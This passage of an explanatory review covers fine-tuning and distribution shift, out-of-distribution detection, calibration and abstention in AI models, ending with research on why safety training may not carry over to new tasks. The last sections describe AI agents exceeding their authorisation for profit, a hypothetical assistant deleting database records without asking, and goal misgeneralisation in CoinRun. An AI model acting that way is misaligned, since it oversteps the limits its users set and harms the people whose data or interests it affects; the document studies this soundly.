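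Models at the peak can correctly classify some images that ordinary models cannot. The ordinary models in the comparison all misclassified the same 4.8% or so of ImageNet's test images, but one pretrained BiT model, stopped at its peak, classified a tenth of those correctly. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks.

Forgetting what was learned in pretraining evidently doesn't fully explain the decline. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the old class labels didn't help either, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

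### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers a more specific explanation. A classifier consists of pretrained features and a final linear layer, the head. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random head and updates it together with the features. While the head is still wrong, training changes the features too, mostly for inputs that resemble the training examples. The head then adapts to these altered features, so it works less well on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

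A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. Its input is a pair of numbers, and its output is

$$f(x)=v\,(B_1x_1+B_2x_2)$$

where $B=(B_1,B_2)$ holds the features and $v$ is the head. The correct output is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already found the ideal features, $B=(1,1)$, and the head starts at $v=0$. The training data contain only the input $(1,0)$, for which the right answer is 1, so the squared error is $(vB_1-1)^2$. If training moves the weights in very small steps, they change at the rates

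$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-vB_1)B_1,\qquad \frac{dB_1}{dt}=2(1-vB_1)v,\qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt}=0$$

$B_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data. The first two equations imply that $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $v^2-B_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when $vB_1=1$. Substituting $B_1=1/v$ gives $v^4+v^2-1=0$, so $v\approx0.786$ and $B_1\approx1.272$.

On the training input, the model now outputs $0.786\times1.272=1$, which is correct. On the unseen input $(0,1)$, it outputs $0.786\times1=0.786$ instead of 1. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises from 0 to 0.786 during training and the output on $(0,1)$ is closest to 1 at the end. Training only the head gives $v=1$ and the correct output on both inputs.

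The result depends on good pretrained features. If pretraining had instead produced $B=(1,\,1.5)$, training the head alone would give 1.5 for the input $(0,1)$. Fine-tuning everything would give about 1.18, which is closer to the true value because the error from fine-tuning partly cancels the error in the features.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks trained with squared error. To compare fine-tuning with head-only training, they assume that one set of features suits both ID and OOD inputs and that pretraining has nearly found it. The training data must also leave some directions of the input space unused, as they leave $x_2$ unused here, and OOD inputs must vary in those directions. With perfect features, training the head alone then gives zero OOD error, while fine-tuning from a random head has some OOD error at every moment of training. The minimum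 error that they can guarantee increases with

$$\varphi^2=\left|(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2-(v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2\right|$$

where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ the ideal one. In the example, $\varphi^2$ is 1. It would be 0 if the head started at its ideal value.

### Training the head first

As a remedy, the theory suggests training the head alone and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. In the example, the first stage ends at $v=1$ with no error left, so the second stage changes nothing and the answer to $(0,1)$ stays correct.

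Kumar and colleagues compared this method with the two alternatives on real networks and ten distribution shifts. In one test they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another they trained on satellite pictures of North America and tested on pictures of Africa and Europe. The table gives averages over six ID and ten OOD test sets.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
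| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely imitate their reference sets, so distorted features can do little harm there. The sketches account for about a third of the average OOD gap between the two methods. On the sketches, training only the head was better even on ID data, perhaps because the training set was small, so that case isn't a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

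Direct measurements support part of the mechanism. On pictures of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of ID examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD examples by 0.0167. Training the head first reduced both distances by more than 90%, which fits the theory well. ID features moved more than OOD features, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model the features in the unseen direction don't move at all. A real network shares most of its weights between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the linear model probably describes only part of what happens.

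Training only the head is also no longer the better choice when the pretrained features are weak. Freezing the encoder protects good features, but it also keeps the encoder from learning any that pretraining missed. With a pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the OOD animal pictures and head-only training scored 66%. This may help explain why *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains, training only a linear head gave the lowest OOD robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%.

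The two-stage method lost some ID accuracy on the North American satellite pictures, scoring 51.8% compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from a reasonable head also doesn't guarantee robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which already scored 76.6% on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned model still lost almost 5 points under shift. That head was better than a random one but not the best for ImageNet, so some distortion is consistent with the theory.

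### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues accept that fine-tuning changes the model and then undo part of the change. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single model of the same size, so it costs no more to run.

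With $a=0.5$, the averaged CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on average over the five shifts. It beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points under shift, and it also beat zero-shot CLIP on both. On six other shifts, including satellite and wildlife pictures, the averaged model gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the fine-tuned one and lost at most 0.3 points on the reference data. Averaging also helped at the learning rate that had damaged robustness the most.

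When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores, which makes it easier to see why averaging helps. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a violin 8 for "violin" and 3 for "cello", and the fine-tuned model scores it 4 and 5. The averages are 6 and 4, so the averaged model correctly chooses "violin". This works if each model is more confident where it is more often right. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

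It is more surprising that averaging works when every layer has changed. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in a region where any weighted average of the two sets of weights also gives a good model. Wortsman and colleagues observed this in their experiments but had no proof that it must happen.

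Fine-tuning can move a model out of that region. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on images with parts masked out and finds that an intermediate value of $a$ no longer gives close to the best result. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned weights may be too far from the pretrained ones.

WiSE-FT also needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. Encoders without a text side have no zero-shot classifier, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a model in which only the head was trained with one that has gone through both stages of head-first training. CLIP has a zero-shot classifier for any list of class names, but it isn't always useful. In the same paper, CLIP scores 50.5% on ID and 51.6% on OOD tissue samples in a tumour-detection test where guessing would score about 50%. Averaging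 can still help when zero-shot accuracy is poor, as it did on the satellite and wildlife pictures, where CLIP scored under 30% before fine-tuning.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a violin", and continues to train the model to match pictures with captions. Keeping the same objective is meant to disturb the representation less. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which FLYP improved robustness, but their own results are mixed.

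One study fine-tuned several models on small datasets and measured the average change in their accuracy on other datasets. For a CLIP model pretrained on 12 million image-text pairs, accuracy fell by 7.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.4 points with FLYP. For one pretrained on 2 billion pairs, FLYP hardly helped, reducing the drop from 37.4 to 36.6 points. For SigLIP and SigLIP 2, FLYP was about 3 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

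Wortsman and colleagues provide further evidence that the choice of loss isn't enough to preserve robustness. They fine-tuned BASIC, a large relative of CLIP, on half of ImageNet with a contrastive loss. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised accuracy under shift by over 7 points, so contrastive fine-tuning had still removed robustness that averaging could recover.

### When more pretraining data means a larger loss

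Hwang and colleagues built their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, from eight variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. They fine-tune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for every variant. For variant $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RI}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

where $n$ is 8, $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on variant $j$ after fine-tuning on variant $i$, and $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy before. This is relative robustness, averaged over test sets. The table shows the mean over all eight choices of fine-tuning data, in percentage points, for vision transformers of the same design. Every model had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

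| Method | Pretrained on ImageNet | On a larger ImageNet, 14 million pictures | On OpenAI's 400 million pairs | On LAION's 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Head only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Head first, then everything | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT, $a=0.5$ | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |

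EWC adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier training.

The models pretrained on the most data had the highest accuracy on the shifted sets before full fine-tuning and the lowest after it. The LAION model's average fell from about 60% to a little over 20%, while the ImageNet model's stayed slightly above 40%. Training the head first barely helped the two large-data models. Both already had a trained ImageNet head, so a random head can't explain their drop in accuracy.

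This loss is much larger than the one Wortsman and colleagues measured, and the size of the fine-tuning set probably explains much of the difference. They used all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, whereas ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures and ImageNet-R has 30,000. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the LAION model on ImageNet's validation pictures, a small set of ordinary photographs, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R still fell from 68.8% to 36.3%. Unusual picture styles in the fine-tuning set therefore weren't the cause. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on subsets of ImageNet's training pictures, the smallest subsets did the most harm.

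A further experiment tested whether CLIP's training method was responsible. Three CLIP models of the same size, pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, lost 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points of accuracy on the shifted sets after fine-tuning. The model pretrained on the fewest pairs had started 10 points behind the one pretrained on the most, but ended up about twice as accurate. The losses were larger after fine-tuning on photographs of 196 kinds of car. The model pretrained on 100 million pairs fell from 38.6% to 28.6%, and the one pretrained on 2 billion fell from 48.7% to 4.8%.

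These comparisons make the amount of pretraining data a plausible cause, but they don't isolate it. The 100-million-pair model came from another group's study of how CLIP learns to read text in pictures, so its data may differ in content as well as size. The learning rate also matters. Hwang and colleagues used the same rate for all the models in the table. Lower rates reduced the LAION model's loss but left it far above the 5.5 points lost by the model pretrained on 14 million pictures. Hwang and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism.

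The large-data models were better before fine-tuning, and training only a head lowered their scores by 2 points, so the results don't mean that developers should prefer small pretraining sets. WiSE-FT also did much better when the average stayed closer to the original model. With $a=0.1$, OpenAI's model lost 1.6 points and LAION's lost 2.4. Hwang and colleagues chose that value by looking at the test results, so a developer without shifted data might not find it. A model that is nine tenths original has also probably learned less of the new task.

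### Low-rank fine-tuning and language models

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts how fine-tuning can change a model. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction,

$$W'=W+UV$$

where $U$ has few columns and $V$ equally few rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers and a rank of 8, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824, about 2% as many. One might expect such a small change to preserve robustness.

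Hwang and colleagues found contradictory results for LoRA. For the LAION model with a trained ImageNet head, LoRA lost only 3.6 points, compared with 38.1 for full fine-tuning. For a LAION model of the same design with CLIP's zero-shot classifier, it lost 52.5 points, compared with 37.4. The loss in the first setting may be small partly because the model learned little. It reached only 58.6% accuracy on the ImageNet-A pictures it had trained on, while full fine-tuning reached 100%. When trained on ImageNet-C's altered pictures, LoRA even lowered accuracy on the training data, from 63.0% to 39.8%. Training few weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, and a robustness score for LoRA means little without the accuracy on the new task.

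Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and Wortsman and colleagues left language models to future work. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which updating only a small part of the network improved OOD performance, which agrees with their theory. Language models can also lose OOD accuracy during long fine-tuning on a single narrow rule, as in the card game with changed values. Accuracy may be too limited a measure for language models, since fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how they respond to unrelated requests.

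## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and judging confidence

A model that gets unfamiliar inputs wrong can still be fairly safe to use if a program flags those inputs, or if low confidence warns the user. Generalising to an unfamiliar input, recognising it as unfamiliar, and judging whether an answer is likely to be wrong are different tasks, and a system can do one without the others.

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may label a pencil sketch of a cat correctly with 99% confidence. It has generalised, but its confidence gives no sign that sketches are new to it. For a photograph that shows a cat and a dog together, it may give each label 50%. That split is a useful warning about the answer, but the photograph is still of a familiar kind. A separate program could detect that the sketch has no colour without being able to tell what it shows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in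 *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a case where generalisation, confidence and detection all fail. The classifier may confidently call an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

### Three detection scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the classifier's top answer:

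$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_y p(y\mid x)$$

If the classifier gives "cat" 0.97 and "dog" 0.03, the score is 0.97. A program flags every input whose score is below a chosen threshold.

Other scores measure distance in feature space. From the training data, researchers compute the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest class is

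$$D(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 units from the class average adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance if it is in the first feature, but 2²/0.25 = 16 if it is in the second.

For CLIP, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, propose a score that needs only a list of class names. It is the highest class probability from CLIP's usual zero-shot classification:

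$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the picture's similarity to the caption for class $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Ming and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1, far above its value in CLIP's training. In an invented example with three classes, a picture with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 scores 0.367. An unrelated picture with similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 scores 0.337, barely more than the 1/3 it would get if all three captions matched equally well. The scores are not probabilities that a picture belongs to one of the classes, and with 100 classes, the threshold in one experiment was about 0.011.

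### The false alarm rate

A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The false alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. A lower rate is better, and random guessing gives a rate of 95%.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads 20 film reviews and 20 texts of other kinds. Its confidence is 0.97 on one of the other texts and at most 0.88 on the remaining 19. Flagging every text with a confidence of 0.88 or less catches 19 of the 20, or 95%. If six reviews also fall in that range, the false alarm rate is 6/20, or 30%. A few confident mistakes can change this rate considerably. If a second one of the other texts had a confidence of 0.96, the threshold would have to rise to 0.96 to still catch 95%, and perhaps 14 reviews would be flagged.

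Image studies usually reverse the roles of ID and OOD inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass and report the share of OOD images that also pass (FPR95). In the example, if 19 of the 20 reviews and 11 of the 20 other texts have a confidence of at least 0.60, the FPR95 is 55%.

### Text classifiers

In their 2020 study of BERT, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers on SST-2's film reviews and tested whether low confidence could be used to detect texts from five other datasets. These texts were all in English but were not reviews, and included newsgroup posts on topics such as motorcycles and space, image captions, and sentences from a translation dataset. The table gives false alarm rates at 95% recall.

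| Model | Newsgroup posts | Image captions | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100% | 61% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 94% | 92% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 71% | 63% | 63.1% |
| BERT, smaller | 35% | 22% | 33.0% |
| BERT, larger | 29% | 23% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 22% | 61% | 43.0% |

The pretrained transformers were clearly better on average, and some older models did worse than chance. For example, given a random newsgroup post and a random film review, the bag-of-words model was less confident about the post only 17% of the time, so it was usually more confident about text unrelated to its task.

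RoBERTa generalised better than BERT in the same study but had a higher average false alarm rate. On image captions, its false alarm rate was no better than the bag-of-words model's. Yet a random caption got lower confidence than a random review 89% of the time with RoBERTa and 77% of the time with the bag-of-words model. RoBERTa's false alarm rate at 95% recall was probably high because it was very confident about a minority of the captions.

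### CLIP as a detector

Ming and colleagues used ImageNet's class names as the list and tested CLIP on pictures of plants, animals, scenes and textures from other classes. With a ViT-L/14 encoder and no further training, CLIP wrongly accepted an average of 38% of these OOD pictures as ImageNet classes. When the list contained only car models, CLIP with a smaller encoder accepted only 0.08% of the unrelated pictures.

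Training a linear classifier on CLIP's features raised ImageNet accuracy from 73% to 84%, but maximum softmax probability then detected unfamiliar inputs less well than zero-shot detection did, with an FPR95 of 54%. The features still contained the necessary information, since the energy score from the same classifier reduced the FPR95 to 29%. The energy score depends on the overall size of the raw class scores, which softmax discards.

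Shortcuts can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ming and colleagues tested bird classifiers on pictures that had the same backgrounds as the bird pictures but showed other objects, such as a boat on water. Zero-shot CLIP failed to flag 6% of them as unfamiliar, while a fine-tuned classifier failed to flag 40%. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning on pictures in which the background predicted the kind of bird.

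Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 other ImageNet models. Among zero-shot models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION followed separate trends, and at equal accuracy, those trained on OpenAI's data were better at detection on three of the five OOD sets.

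Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but did not reliably improve detection, and some fine-tuned models were worse detectors than zero-shot CLIP. This comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Tu and colleagues used the caption-based score for zero-shot models and maximum softmax probability for the rest. Ming and colleagues found that the choice of score alone can make a large difference.

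### CLIP's calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

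Earlier work had found CLIP unusually well calibrated, but it had mainly tested models trained on OpenAI's data. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on 80 million LAION image-text pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the source and amount of training data both matter.

A simple method called temperature scaling corrected much of the problem. It divides all of a model's class scores by one number, chosen on held-out data to make the model's confidence more accurate. After Tu and colleagues chose this number for each model using half of ImageNet's validation images, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including on shifted test sets. On ImageNet-A, the correction reduced CLIP's calibration error but did not clearly help the other models. CLIP's confidence was therefore wrong in a fairly consistent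 way, so one number could correct it across several distributions.

### What the scores leave out

Li and colleagues argue that a better threshold or formula cannot fully fix these methods, because a classifier's confidence and features measure something other than whether an input is OOD. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance separated these from dogs. Given one image from the training classes and one of a dog, it ranked them correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

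Larger models learn more distinctions, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on examples of both ID and OOD features, which no real detector would have. Even with a very large encoder pretrained on web-scale data, the classifier's error was more than 5% on classes similar to ImageNet's. This is good evidence of a limit for these encoders, but detection can still be useful, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

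Detection can also conflict with generalisation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted pictures of the old classes by over 10%. The same conflict appeared with a language model trained on MNLI, whose confidence scores failed to identify more than 95% of SNLI examples as unfamiliar. SNLI poses the same task as MNLI, so high confidence would be appropriate wherever the model's answers were right. Developers have to decide whether a model should flag such inputs or answer them.

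### No fixed list and no known training set

CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so the usual definition of detection doesn't fit it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the definition researchers now use instead, in which a picture is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. A photograph of a wolf is OOD for a list of dog breeds but becomes ID when the user adds "wolf". This definition is practical for sorting pictures, but it doesn't depend on whether a picture resembles the training data. An odd drawing of a poodle counts as ID for the list of dog breeds even if CLIP's training data contained nothing like it.

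A chatbot usually has no list of permitted answers either, so one might instead flag texts to which a model gives a low probability. But Li and colleagues show why even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$, the density of ID inputs, is not enough. In their example, ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on $p(x)$ would flag −2 before 1.5, because −2 is rarer among ID inputs. But the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at $x$ is $e^{2x-2}$, which is about 0.002 at −2 and 2.7 at 1.5, so 1.5 is more likely to be OOD. Calculating this ratio requires knowing how OOD inputs are distributed, which the developers of a general-purpose model rarely know.

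### Language models' confidence

Judging whether an answer is right avoids this problem because it requires no boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Language models can often judge this fairly well before post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence in the meaning of an answer, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

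The training loss helps explain why some language models are better calibrated than others. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model minimises its average logarithmic loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use losses with this property, which are called proper losses. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer, doesn't. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. Letting base models reason step by step also harmed calibration.

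*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without the chat format. The format still has an effect, since tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore get an inflated confidence estimate.

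Post-training doesn't have to worsen calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's token-level confidence as a reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. These tests don't show that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar topics.

### Saying "I don't know"

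Even a well-calibrated model may answer when it should abstain, partly because of how benchmarks award points. Most give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost $c$ points and a right one earned 1, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

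*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests abstention on 20 datasets, ranging from school mathematics to medical dialogues. Some questions omit a necessary fact, and others concern events after a model's training cut-off. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which samples 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, notes that the datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

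The leading models of 2025 struggled on most of the datasets, and larger models were no better at abstaining. Training for reasoning raised accuracy but made abstention worse. More accurate models abstained more appropriately on mathematics problems with missing information, but less appropriately on questions about events after the training cut-off. The questions about later events are the closest to a test of unfamiliar inputs, since a problem with a missing number can otherwise be ordinary.

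Later work supports the finding about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and traces the weakness to the reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, even when the model goes on to answer an unsolvable one, so such models may already have the information they need to abstain. Detecting an unanswerable question is then a separate problem from declining to answer it, and a carefully written system prompt, which *AbstentionBench* found helpful, may make models decline more reliably without changing how well they detect such questions.

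### What a detector can trigger

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys possible responses when a detector flags an unfamiliar input. The system can switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance or ask a human to take over. After a lasting change, such as a new road layout, engineers can retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Monitors need to work over different timescales, because the lights in a warehouse can fail in an instant, while crops change a farm robot's surroundings over weeks.

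Which response is useful also depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 30%, which is about the larger BERT's average. It raises 950 correct alarms and 299,700 false ones. A person checking them all would find about one real case in every 316 alarms and would probably soon stop looking carefully. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers specify acceptable error rates in advance instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

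A good detection score doesn't guarantee safety. A system that is right 99% of the time can cause a serious accident in the remaining 1%. Unfamiliar inputs may also be harmless, and the model may make dangerous errors on familiar ones that it learned badly. In Hodge and colleagues' example of a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the conditions the designers planned for. The car could also misread a European sign that its model never learned properly, and a detector that looks only for foreign signs would miss that error.

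## Why safe behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs

After pretraining, developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests and to respect limits on what it may do. This safety training uses far less data than pretraining, which gives rise to the following argument:

1. Pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training.
2. A model's abilities extend to inputs that safety training never covered.
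3. Therefore a model can be competent on inputs where its restraint is untested.

Suppose developers train an office assistant to ask before deleting emails, and a company then lets it manage a customer database. The model learned enough about databases in pretraining to delete records, but its safety training only involved emails, so nobody knows whether it will ask first. The task is in-distribution for pretraining but out-of-distribution for safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for this in 2023, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists it as one of two basic ways safety training fails.

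A model's restraint may still hold on inputs where it hasn't been tested. Predicting unsafe behaviour there requires the further assumption that restraint carries over to new inputs less well than ability does.

### Objections to the premises

Comparing the amounts of pretraining and safety data exaggerates the difference in coverage, because pretraining text includes laws, safety manuals and arguments about right and wrong, which also teach a model a good deal about harm and permission. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that what a model learns about alignment in pretraining still influences it after later training. Developers can also widen the safety data, but they can't cover everything. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule for a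 household robot, such as never leaving a blanket on a heater or giving a one-year-old a whole blueberry.

Only some abilities carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Language models that could add in base 10 often failed in base 9. But *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports a gain outside the field of the training tasks and links it to skills that both kinds of work require, such as keeping to a goal and checking the result. When a model loses ability as well as restraint, the loss of restraint matters less, though a clumsy agent can still delete the wrong records.

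The most doubtful premise is the unstated one, that restraint generalises only narrowly. Safe behaviour can also generalise broadly, because pretraining supplies the concepts it needs. If a model already has a usable concept of permission, a little safety training may teach it to respect permissions in general.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) supports this objection with tests of agents that can profit by exceeding their authorisation. Training on the task alone improved authorised work but also increased profitable violations. Agents with safety training committed fewer violations on 24 new tasks, including when the permission was worded differently. They also respected separate limits for each account, although the limit in training had applied to the total. They used wider permission when the researchers granted it, so they had not simply become timid.

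Those tests varied how a permission was expressed and allocated. Results were worse in an older test that changed the form of the task. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 language models on 1,442 harmful requests. The models mostly responded safely when given the requests directly. Most did worse when they had to choose the better of two answers, one harmful and one harmless, or judge whether an answer was safe. Mou and colleagues suggest that developers had trained models to write safe answers but neglected training them to judge answers. Newer models may have closed this gap.

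### Staying capable with the wrong aim

A system can fail on an unfamiliar input because its abilities do not carry over. It can also remain capable but pursue the wrong aim, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. "Aim" here means the outcome the system's behaviour reliably produces, whether or not the system has desires.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin was always at the right end during training, but the researchers put it in random reachable places for the test. The agent still ran competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin. An agent that had lost its competence would have died or got stuck on the way.

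The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running to the right end earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour seeking the coin over running to the right end. The right end served as a shortcut, as grass does for a model meant to recognise cows.

A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 such levels kept running past coins, even though it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference plausibly came from better avoidance of obstacles, according to the paper.

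For safety, this kind of failure is often worse than incompetence, because the system applies its skills to the wrong aim. An AI office assistant might have learned to ask before deleting emails, or to ask only when a particular email program is open. Both rules produce the same behaviour in training.

### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (May 2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues compared how well safety and ability carry over to new tasks. They trained student models to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one that did the same tasks but ignored safety. They then measured how closely each student matched its teacher on tasks the student had not been trained on.

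In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to cope with a disturbing force of up to 20% of the aircraft's weight. The student networks trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

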